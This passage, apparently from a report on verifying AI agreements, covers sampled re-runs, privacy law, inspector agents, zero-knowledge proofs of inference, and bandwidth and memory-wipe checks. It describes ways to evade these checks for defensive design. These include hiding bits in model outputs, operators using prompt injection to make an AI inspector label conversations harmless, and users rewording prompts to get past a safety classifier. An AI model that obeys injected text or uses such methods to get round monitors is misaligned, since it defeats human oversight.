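Baker and colleagues worry that an archive of usage data could leak even if the verifier never touched it. The data could include medical records or classified intelligence. Hackers could attack the archive, and courts or the operator's own government could demand access to it. Cost is a smaller problem, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

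Some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which means the company does not keep their prompts. An operator under inspection would have to withdraw this promise or exempt those customers from checks. If all these customers were exempt, a cheating operator could hide its own forbidden work by running it under a zero-retention account.

European law also limits what personal data companies can keep for verification. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, and companies may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Verification could count as such a purpose. Article 6 allows companies to process data when a legal obligation requires it, and Article 17 makes a matching exception to people's right to have their data erased.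 But the obligation has to come from EU or member state law, and that law has to be proportionate to its aim. An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough for a company that serves Europeans.

A law that made AI companies keep every prompt would be hard to justify as proportionate. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years. Those records showed only who had contacted whom and when, while stored prompts would also show what people wrote.

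Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the problem, which the parties could combine:

- Customers with small amounts of data could simply declare that their use complies, with identity checks on a few of them to confirm that they really are small. However, such customers might not notice if the operator served them a somewhat smaller model than it claimed.
- Large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over when the verifier asks. A hospital could then keep its patients' data in its own systems.
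- The storage period could be short, perhaps a few days, if the checks find no discrepancies.
- The operator could encrypt the archive and store it in a guarded building in the customer's own country.
- The operator could store only a small random sample.

A short storage period weakens the deterrent effect of later checks with better software. It also limits what investigators can do after a failed check, because much of the surrounding traffic will have been deleted.

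Storing only a sample would reduce the archive the most, but the operator can't be allowed to choose the sample. Baker and colleagues describe a rule under which the operator keeps only the records whose hashes fall in a certain range, but they note that the operator could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell where the operator wanted. In a more feasible version, the verifier picks from the hashes without seeing the data, and the operator keeps the matching records. The verifier should pick only after the traffic has passed. If it picked while the model was still answering, the operator could react, for instance by producing duplicates until the verifier picked a harmless one.

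On Cankaya's figures, the verifier might select 10,000 hashes at the end of each day, and the operator could then delete the traffic behind all the others. Even if each hash covered pieces of 150 different requests, the operator would keep at most 1.5 million of the day's 17 billion requests, or about 0.01%. That is much easier to defend as proportionate than keeping them all. The verifier would still hold the hashes of the deleted traffic but could never challenge them.

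### When a re-run does not match

A mismatch can come from a malfunction or from cheating, and Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling them apart the attribution problem. Investigating a mismatch is a privacy risk, because the simplest way to settle the question is to let someone read the data.

When a re-run doesn't match the recorded reply, the sealed server can do much of the investigation without releasing private information. It can repeat the run to rule out a fault of its own, then re-run other requests that the same chip answered around the same time. A passing error would affect one reply, whereas damaged weights in the chip's memory would affect every reply until someone reloaded the model. If the operator says it forgot to report a software update, re-running requests from that period with the corrected settings should reproduce every reply, including those the verifier had not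 yet challenged. That would be hard to arrange if the operator had invented the update to explain away one false reply.

Mistakes in the records are a much more plausible excuse for mismatches than random hardware errors, which are too rare to excuse many of them. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, 200,000 devices would together have about one error a week, and it would be unlikely to affect one of the few sampled requests.

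For findings that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic responses:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in past arms-control treaties.
2. It investigates the suspicious area more closely, for example by sampling more of the traffic from one building.
3. The sealed tests report more than a yes or no.
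4. People look at the operator's declarations, beginning with the operator's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier's inspectors.
5. In extreme cases, the verifier demands that some or all of the operator's AI computers be switched off during the investigation.

The third step need not release much information. Reporting the position of the first wrong token in a 300-token reply takes about eight bits, and that position might already suggest whether rounding or a different model caused the error. But Baker and colleagues warn that outputs of a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the users' data.

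At the fourth step, a person may read the prompt. Having the operator's staff read it first limits the loss of privacy, because some of them may already have access to such data. It still breaks a promise if the company told customers that nobody would read their conversations. The person who asked about the rental contract has done nothing wrong and probably never learns of the investigation. An agreement could require the operator to remove names first or ask large customers for permission, but neither rule would work well for evidence of a serious violation.

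A dishonest verifier could also trigger investigations by having its machine report false mismatches whenever it found traffic from a certain company. Each false report would give the verifier a pretext for asking to see more. The fault budget therefore has to limit how often mismatches reported by only one party's machine can lead to the later steps. Mismatches that the third party's machine confirms could count for more.

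The list gives the parties options but doesn't guarantee the clear finding that Cankaya wants. Cankaya asks experts in other kinds of arms control how to design a procedure that would guarantee one. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a cheater can't build up a large violation from many small, deniable ones. An honest operator with poor records would then sometimes be penalised for violations it had not committed.

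### Screening prompts for forbidden uses

Re-running a request doesn't require understanding the text, but catching forbidden uses of approved models does. Cankaya would leave that to inspector agents, AI models that examine evidence and return a verdict. Only agents that judge the purpose of a conversation need to see its text. As an example of a check that doesn't need it, Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used readings such as power draw and temperature to judge whether chips were training or running a model.

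AI companies already analyse conversations automatically. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses AI models to find patterns in how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system anonymises and aggregates conversation data and leaves out private details. It can also detect coordinated misuse, although Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately does not connect Clio's results to automatic enforcement.

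*What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio found many users who had worded their prompts to get round the company's safety classifier, the software that flags forbidden requests. Clio also found groups of harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged and groups of harmful ones that it had missed. Automated screening can therefore find real violations, but even a leading developer's classifier made mistakes.

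Clio protects people by reporting only what many conversations have in common, but a verifier looking for a single request for help with a biological weapon would need a verdict on that one conversation. The company that runs Clio also already holds the data. If the summaries went to a rival government, they could embarrass the company, because they describe what customers use the product for.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system closer to an inspection. An AI auditor inside an enclave examines a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions. A fixed filter limits each answer to true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret and asking, for example, whether the code implemented the paper's method.

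Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most two bits, and a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. Without a cap, an outsider could extract a secret key with yes-or-no questions by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron concludes that the cap makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit key, but seven sessions of 40 yes-or-no questions would be enough, so the number of sessions needs a limit too.

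The auditor also writes a full explanation of its answers, which it encrypts so that only the audited company can open it. A recomputation server could do the same. After a mismatch or a flagged conversation, the operator would learn the reason and could decide whether to show it to the verifier, and neither side would have to open the prompt at first. But the prototype sends parts of the private files out of the enclave to an outside company's AI model, which a sealed server could not allow. Rowstron expects that enclaves on AI chips will eventually make this unnecessary.

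Screening the sampled traffic could catch forbidden uses of an approved model, which a matching re-run can't reveal and which may be among the most dangerous violations. Software can do this on a random sample without showing it to anyone. The AI Futures Project lists privacy-preserving AI auditing among the technologies it hopes to accelerate.

Commenters on Cankaya's draft objected that inspector agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could hide among them until the verifier learned to ignore the warnings. Forbidden requests are rare, so most alarms would probably concern innocent people, such as a novelist plotting a murder or a nurse asking about lethal doses. If each alarm could lead to a person reading the conversation, screening would expose far more private text than recomputation does.

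Operators can also try to manipulate the inspector through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a conversation that tell the inspector to label it harmless. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out without making the audit worse, and relies instead on a permanent record of what the inspector read, which preserves evidence of the attempt. That could deter an operator that fears exposure, but only if someone later examines the record.

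Screening is also easier to repurpose. Changing the instructions of a program that looks for weapons research could make it look for journalists' sources or political dissent, whereas a program that compares tokens can't search for anything. The verifier can't make that change alone, because the operator must sign every program. But this doesn't protect users if both governments want the change, and if old prompts were archived, the governments could apply the new instructions to past conversations too.

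A limit on questions is harder to apply here than in Rowstron's audits. If an inspector agent gave one of four answers about each of 10,000 sampled conversations a day, its answers could carry up to 20,000 bits a day, enough to leak most of a 3,000-byte prompt. The parties could instead release only a daily count of flagged conversations, which takes at most 14 bits. The verifier would then know that something was wrong but not where, and would have to begin an investigation to learn more.

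## Could a cryptographic proof replace the sealed server?

The sealed room is needed only because checking the reply requires a machine that the operator does not control to read the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. The operator would rerun the sampled request on its own hardware and produce a file proving that the approved model gives the recorded reply. The verifier would check the file on an ordinary computer, without receiving the prompt, the reply or the weights.

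Cankaya calls replacing the sealed server with a cryptographic proof "plan B", to be adopted if proofs mature. The parties would keep the taps, commitments and random challenges but could drop the three rival machines and the fault budget. In July 2026, the supplement to *Plan A* said that such proofs required too much computation. Results from November 2026 show that this is no longer true for sampled checks, although none of the new systems proves everything an inspection would need.

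### What the proof has to show

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the prompt, *r* for the seed of the random numbers and *y* for the reply. *F* is the exact procedure for running the model. The operator commits to the weights in advance.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for customers, which anyone with the request and the visible reply can check. An inspector should see neither, so a proof for inspectors would also have to show that the hidden request and reply, packed as they were on the cable, produce the hash that the tap recorded.

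Proving the hashing should add little time. Solberg's system proves one step of a common hash function in about 2.8 microseconds, so the roughly 470 steps needed for 150 packets of 200 bytes would take just over a millisecond. The proof would also have to cover unpacking the packets into tokens and, if the tap recorded encrypted traffic, decrypting them. Song's design keeps a service's standing instructions and the model's chain of thought hidden while proving that they were part of the run. Users' prompts could probably stay hidden in the same way.

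The model's architecture usually does not stay hidden, because the checker needs the list of equations that the run must satisfy, and that list normally reveals how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Song aims to hide the architecture too, but has so far put off hiding the differences between types of architecture. An operator that treats its architecture as a trade secret would therefore reveal details that it could have kept secret in a sealed room.

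In return, a proof would convince more people. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out that anyone can check a proof, and that its guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip maker. Third countries would not have to decide whose machine to trust. Cankaya adds that the prospect of proofs strengthens the sealed room even before proofs are practical, because an operator that forges a verdict today risks someone later demanding a proof of the same traffic.

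### From a model run to a list of equations

To make a proof, the operator records every intermediate number of the run and commits to the list. The numbers have to satisfy equations, for instance that each entry of a matrix product equals the sum of the products of the corresponding row and column entries. Checking every equation separately would take as long as running the model, so proof systems turn long lists into polynomials and test those at random points.

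Two short lists show why this works. Suppose the correct list is (3, 8) and the operator enters (3, 9). The line through the first pair is 3 + 5*t*, and through the second, 3 + 6*t*. They agree only at *t* = 0, so a test at any other point exposes the change. Longer lists need polynomials with more variables, but two different ones still agree at only a tiny share of the possible points. The operator derives the test points from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it can produce the proof alone but can't choose convenient points. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim survives at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

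Each test reveals a little about the underlying numbers. A zero-knowledge system mixes in random values so that the checker learns nothing from the answers. Solberg's system omits this step, so it is meant for models with public weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs without it would reveal secret weights. An inspection running 10,000 checks a day would reach that number in two days.

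Additions and multiplications fit this scheme well, but rounding does not. Suppose the model has to round 2,347 to the nearest hundred. The operator supplies the answer, 23 hundreds, and the remainder, 47. The proof then needs the equation 2,347 = 100 × 23 + 47 and a separate check that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without that check, the operator could claim that the answer is 5 hundreds, with a remainder of 1,847. Steps such as exponentials need lookups in a table. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

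Proof systems also use modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value, about 2.1 billion in Solberg's system. If that value were 17, 3 × 7 would come to 4, so the false claim that 3 × 7 = 4 would pass. Every equation therefore needs limits that keep its numbers from wrapping around.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic makes these proofs harder, because chips round during a sum as well as at the end, and the size of each number determines where the rounding falls. Most proof systems avoid the problem by using a version of the model that has only whole numbers, which is not the version companies serve. On a standard test text, Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, about 41 tokens of a 300-token reply would differ, so an honest operator could not prove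 the reply it had sent.

Operators could serve the whole-number version to their users. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the loss of quality may be small. Serving it would still mean asking companies to change their product for the inspection.

Alternatively, the proof could accept any token that came close to being selected. The critic who examined *Plan A*'s verification methods in the summer of 2026 estimated that this would let an operator hide about 0.3 bits per token, or about 90 bits in a 300-token reply. The tolerant re-runs that Rinberg and colleagues tested would allow about 24. The critic also proved the chip's floating-point arithmetic exactly, which took about ten times as long as proving whole-number arithmetic.

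### How fast the provers have become

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2; Solberg says the proof took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that zkGPT covered only a single token and zkLLM only parts of the calculation, so the 803 seconds may understate the time for a complete proof. Their system covers every token of a reply, at about 86 tokens a minute for Google's small Gemma 3 model.

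Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) announced FlashProve, a provable inference prototype built with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify requirements to pace AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. The operator must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

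| System | Size of model | Tokens per second on one chip | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 110 | yes |

The figures are not fully comparable, because the chips differ and the proofs cover different things. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and where it stops.

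### Is the cost tolerable?

Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could show each day that the share of violations is below 0.028%. zkLLM takes 803 seconds per proof, so 100 chips could make about 10,760 proofs a day. If none revealed a violation, the rule of three would put the share below 0.028% with 95% confidence.

The critic of *Plan A* started from a much worse measurement. In tests with tiny models, proving one output token took over a million times as long as running the model. The critic still thought this might be acceptable, because an operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then expect to send out only a few gigabytes of false tokens before being caught.

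One of the plan's authors agreed that sampling makes a high overhead easier to tolerate. After asking specialists, though, he or she replied that each proof has to cover every token of the context. With 10,000 tokens of context, that would multiply the computation needed to prove a single new token by another 10,000. On Cankaya's figures, the fleet would produce about five trillion tokens a day, and the operator could complete about one proof every two days.

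Cankaya's estimate, unlike the critic's, already includes the context, because zkLLM's time covers all 2,048 tokens. The estimate holds for prompts and replies that fit within that length, and for a model the same size as the one zkLLM was timed on.

The critic answered that a proof could cover a single step. To calculate the next token, a model uses stored intermediate results for the earlier text, called keys and values. If the operator had committed to these results, it could prove that the new token followed from them without proving how they arose. The critic estimated that they take up about 30 kilobytes per token for one large model. A false step could then corrupt these results as well as the token, which would raise the amount of information a cheater could hide from gigabytes to tens of terabytes. The operator would also have to keep or regenerate about 150 petabytes of these results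 a day, none of which normally passes the tap.

A simpler solution is to prove whole requests. A proof that covers the context can check every token of the reply at the same time, and the operator had to process the same context when it answered. The overhead per request then does not grow by a factor of 10,000. (Long conversations are an exception, because the operator reuses results from earlier turns and the proof may have to start from the beginning.) Each chip in Cankaya's fleet answers about 85,000 requests a day, which gives these costs:

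| Method | Computation compared with the original request | Chips for 10,000 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Re-runs on three parties' machines | 10 times on each | 4 |
| Proofs, at the top of Solberg's range | 50 times | 6 |
| Proofs, at FlashProve's highest overhead | 94 times | 11 |
| Proofs, at the critic's overhead | 1,000,000 times | 118,000 |

At a millionfold overhead, proving whole requests would take more than half of the fleet. The newest systems have far lower overhead, and their proofs need only a few more chips than re-runs and no sealed room. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents on rented hardware, or $640 a day for 10,000 checks.

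These comparisons are rough. Solberg's overhead excludes the work of adding zero knowledge, and FlashProve's is for proofs that normally check only one token. Neither includes the work of linking the proof to the tap's hashes. However, Song notes that FlashProve's overhead is measured against the time a server takes to read text. Writing replies is slower, so the overhead against a real service should be lower. Proving time also grows faster than the length of the text. Solberg's prover needed 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384, the longest text it was tested on, and many requests to coding assistants are far longer than that.

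### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several groups have given up the near-certainty of a full proof to save time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the operator commit to all the intermediate numbers of a run in a Merkle tree. The checker then follows a few random paths back from the output to the input. At each step, the operator opens the numbers on the path, and the checker confirms that they are consistent.

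This check would probably miss a single altered number. It relies on the finding that models which behave differently also differ in many of their intermediate numbers, so checking a few paths is likely to reveal a discrepancy. Attempts to fake a matching run failed in tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one. But each path ends at the input, so the method does not hide the prompt from the checker. The checker also receives actual weights and intermediate numbers, and could collect more of the model with every challenge.

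*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also has the operator commit to its intermediate numbers, but it uses polynomials instead of hashes and concentrates the checks on the layers that matter most to the output. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the operator's computing time. The commitment makes it infeasible to change a number afterwards, but it doesn't show that the declared model produced the number, so the protection against a false run is again statistical. The client who wrote the prompt does the checking, so the design doesn't try to hide the prompt. The design also needs a trusted party to generate the system's public values and keep the secret used to generate them. Two rival states would struggle to find such a party.

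*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges the calculation so that they don't affect the other tokens. The user knows in advance what scores the right model gives for the hidden tokens. A provider that runs a different model gets these scores wrong, and it can't treat the hidden tokens differently because it can't tell where they are. For a 100-token prompt, its chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000.

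The test separated models clearly. Rounding noise changed the scores by at most 10.9 on Pal and colleagues' scale, while even a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. One version ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method they compared it with. However, a provider that skips one of the 103 tokens passes 97% of the time. The secrecy is also unsuited to an inspection, because it hides the prompt from the operator, who in a data centre already has it, and the user who wrote the prompt is the one who checks the result. A verifier could therefore use the method only for requests it had planted itself.

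Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The operator serves its normal floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. The proof covers a random selection of these blocks and allows a small rounding error in each. Because every block starts from its own recorded inputs, the errors don't build up, and the operator doesn't need a whole-number version of the model. The checker can see the user's request but not the weights or standing instructions.

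By default, the system accepts a reply if less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens break the rules. This limit is strict enough to catch a provider that answers with a cheaper model, because nearly every block is then wrong, but it is far too loose to stop smuggling. An operator could freely choose 149 tokens of a 300-token reply and hide about 2,400 bits in them. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work, and proving one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds in one of Song's tests.

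### Valid proofs of false statements

A proof shows only that the numbers satisfy the published equations. If the equations leave something out, an operator can prove a false statement, and the file will look like any other valid proof. In the rounding example, omitting the condition on the remainder is enough to let an operator prove that 2,347 rounds to 500. Programmers of other zero-knowledge systems have repeatedly made this kind of mistake.

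Independently written verification programs, like the different software on the sealed room's machines, don't help if the equations are incomplete, because every program would check the same incomplete set.

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol accepts only true statements. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the faster one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs has no formal check. A bug there should not let false statements through, since the verifier would reject the proof, but it could leak the secrets the proof is supposed to hide.

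If someone found years later that the equations were missing a condition, the verifier could add it and challenge any old traffic the operator still had on record.

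## What does a match prove, and what does it leave open?

A matching re-run, like a valid cryptographic proof, supports the claim that the declared program produces the recorded output from the recorded input. In the rental contract example, the approved weights, the declared settings and seed, and the user's question together produce the 300 tokens that crossed the cable, so the reply carries no information from anywhere else. If other chips in the building were secretly working on something, their results are not in this reply unless they were already in the prompt or the seed.

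A verifier usually wants to know more than this, and needs other evidence to find out:

| What a match leaves open | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the operator did the declared work or reached the same result more cheaply | matching intermediate values, limits on spare computing power |
| Whether the agreement permits the program | a list of approved models and code |
| Whether the chips also did something else | bandwidth limits, memory wipes, power meters |
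| Whether all traffic passed the tap | inspections, shielding, sensors |
| Whether the operator has other data centres | chip tracking, intelligence |

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to get out the results of covert work, but doesn't directly prevent the work.

### The right answer by a cheaper route

Baker and colleagues split the check of a declared computation into two parts, following earlier work by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work gives the claimed result. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without doing the work.

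Suppose an operator declares that it added the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time and got 500,000,500,000. A re-run gives the same total, so the declaration is faithful. But multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the product also gives that total, in two operations instead of about a million. The declaration is therefore not unique, and the operator could have spent nearly all the declared computing time on something else.

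This matters only for some purposes. Faithfulness is enough for checking whether the output contains hidden information, because the output is the same either way. A verifier also needs uniqueness to account for all of a site's computing power. Even an honest operator may answer a common question from a stored reply, which takes far less computation than generating a new one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest looking for near-duplicates in the declared work before counting each one as a full computation.

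Re-running part of the work tests faithfulness. For uniqueness, Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen constraints that would be hard to meet with a false declaration. For inference, the verifier can require both the model's tokens and its intermediate values to match. For training, it can require random starting weights and a random data order, so that the operator can't choose either to fit a result prepared in advance. It can also require training code in standard parts, so that each change to the weights visibly follows from the data. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Most of the constraints are rules of thumb, and researchers have tested only some of them.

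### Is the program allowed?

The simplest way to show that a program is permitted is to check it against a list of approved programs. The parties register hashes of the approved weights and inference code, and the sealed server checks that the operator's files have the same hashes before it runs them. *Plan A* takes this approach. The server only has to compare hashes, but somebody has to make the difficult judgement about what a program does before it is approved, and again whenever the operator changes its software.

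An agreement that allowed any program except training would need a way to recognise training. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might start training only if some other calculation ends. To classify that program, a checker would have to know whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

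The theorem rules out a perfect classifier for all programs, but a verifier doesn't need one. It can accept only programs written in a restricted form, such as a fixed list of operations of limited length, and reject any it still can't classify. Honest operators would then sometimes have to rewrite harmless code. The critic who examined *Plan A*'s methods in 2026 had seen no concrete proposal for telling from a program's code whether it trains a model, but tentatively expected the problem to be manageable.

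The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and developers then adjust its weights to favour the successful ones. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. Checking against a list of approved code can confirm that this code produced the replies, but not what anyone later does with them.

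### Keeping each piece of work small

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require the verifier to read the program. They call a data centre's work compartmentalized if it splits into separate input-output pairs, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. They argue that inference has this property naturally and that training a frontier model can't have it, even with algorithms designed to pass the test.

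The operator first commits to its weights and code, which then stay frozen. For any sampled output, it has to show that the frozen files and one small input are enough to reproduce it. One of the paper's authors has given rough figures for the difference between inference and training:

| | Large request | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Text processed | 1 million tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Size of the text | 2 megabytes | 2 terabytes |
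| Data carried over from earlier work | none beyond the input | 10–20 terabytes |

Developers use 30 to 100 trillion tokens for the main training of a modern model. Even a run of one trillion tokens, treated as a single piece of work, would exceed the limit on inputs by a factor of a million.

An operator could divide the run into million-token pieces so that the text in each piece is within the limit. But every piece of a training run starts from the state the previous piece left behind. For Kimi K3, a very large language model, the author puts that state at 10 to 20 terabytes, counting the weights and the running averages that guide training. The frozen files don't contain this state, so it would count as input, and it is five to ten million times the limit. Even if it could be compressed a hundredfold, it would be at least 50,000 times the limit.

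A margin that large leaves room for considerable error, but some legitimate uses would reduce it. A ten-minute video can take up 200 megabytes. If the parties raised the limit to allow such inputs, the uncompressed state would exceed it only 50,000-fold, and the compressed state 500-fold. The parties would also have to restrict how often the operator could replace the frozen files, since each replacement brings in terabytes of new data. The argument also assumes that nearly all outputs are subject to the test, because it places no limit on work that leaves through an untapped route.

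The proposal reveals much less than an approved list does. The verifier needs to know only the size of each piece and whether the outputs match, so the operator could re-run the traffic on its own machine inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. But because the verifier doesn't learn which model ran, the test could support a pause on training but couldn't enforce a rule that operators use only models that have passed certain evaluations. The critic of *Plan A* found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it would work.

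### Why training is harder to sample

An agreement might allow some training, for example below a certain size or on certain data. The verifier would then have to check the training itself, as Shavit proposed, and sampling works less well for checking training.

Training steps are hard to re-run partly because of their size. Re-running one requires the complete training state at that moment, which is different for every step. At 10 to 20 terabytes per state, storing 1,000 of them would take 10 to 20 petabytes, and loading one over a 400-gigabit link would take three to seven minutes. A single step also uses every chip in the run. Four chips would be enough for 10,000 inference checks a day, but repeating a training step that takes ten seconds on 10,000 chips would take them about seven hours.

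Sampling also depends on violations being common. A forbidden model that writes 1% of a site's replies leaves thousands of false records, but a training record could be false in a single segment and genuine everywhere else. If the run has 10,000 segments, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding the false one. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

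A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's overview suggests relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out that AI rules increasingly use total training computation as their main criterion, but depend on companies to report it themselves because no technical check exists. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could provide such a check, even for the largest models.

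### How small must the unexplained part be?

At a site with 200,000 chips, a check that accounted for 95% of them would leave 10,000 unaccounted for. It could still miss a large project, because Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* names three thresholds and says that meeting any one of them would make its author confident of slowing training substantially, given current algorithms:

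- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the computation.
- The operator wipes the machines' memory every few minutes.
- Re-runs limit the covert channel in the outputs to less than 0.01% of its capacity.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds. The tolerant re-runs by Rinberg and colleagues left up to 0.5% of the possible information unexplained, which is about 50 times the third threshold if both figures measure the same thing. Exact re-runs should do much better, but nobody has shown that they work on all of a large site's traffic. Most designs therefore combine re-runs with other measures.

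### Limiting bandwidth

When many machines train a model together, they repeatedly exchange large updates. Machines that serve inference mostly exchange text with users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether a limit on traffic between machines could block training but let inference continue. They used two machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each:

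| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training | 1–3 gigabytes per second |
| Training designed to communicate less | peaks of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Answering text prompts | about 10 kilobytes per second |

A limit of one megabyte per second separated all the training from all the inference. The low-communication method cut total training traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but still exceeded the limit. Ordinary training used about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation, but only a few thousand times as much as image generation at its peak. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

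The test provides little evidence about a determined cheater, because the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines and the operator could have falsified its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also used small models, and they leave open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model. A bandwidth limit also can't distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one.

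Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a similar limit enforced by separate network equipment. Each rack of 72 chips could send and receive up to 125 megabytes per second. The company estimates that this would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model ten times the size of today's largest. An AI model produced the analysis behind that figure, and nobody has built or attacked the system. The multiple also shrinks in proportion as the limit rises, so allowing ten times the bandwidth would reduce it to 35. Lucid Computing says that recomputation, if implemented correctly, gives stronger guarantees. Its own design has the advantage of needing no sealed server, because the equipment only measures and restricts the amount of traffic.

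### Wiping the memory

Hidden work on a chip has to store its progress somewhere. If the operator regularly erases everything and reloads only approved files, such work has to start again each time. The verifier can't simply take the operator's word that the memory is empty, so it uses a test called a proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends the machine a short random seed.
2. The machine calculates a long series of values from the seed, enough to fill its memory.
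3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to calculate them afresh.

Only a machine that has stored the values can answer in time, and storing them leaves no room for anything else. In *Memory Wipes*, for example, Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which its processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. The firm therefore arranged the values so that replacing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

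Amodo Design ran the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could calculate the values, and estimates from this that wiping the working memory of one server with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Wiping the drives too would take more than a day, because the drive in the test slowed to about 160 megabytes per second after the first 12 gigabytes. Amodo Design aims to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped, but has not yet shown this on a large machine.

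Wiping every few minutes is therefore still far from practical. If the operator wiped every five minutes and could spare 5% of its time, each wipe would have to finish in 15 seconds, about 170 times faster than the estimated 43 minutes. A daily 43-minute wipe would take only 3% of the operator's time. One of *Plan A*'s authors suggests keeping drives out of the racks, which would avoid the slowest part of the wipe.

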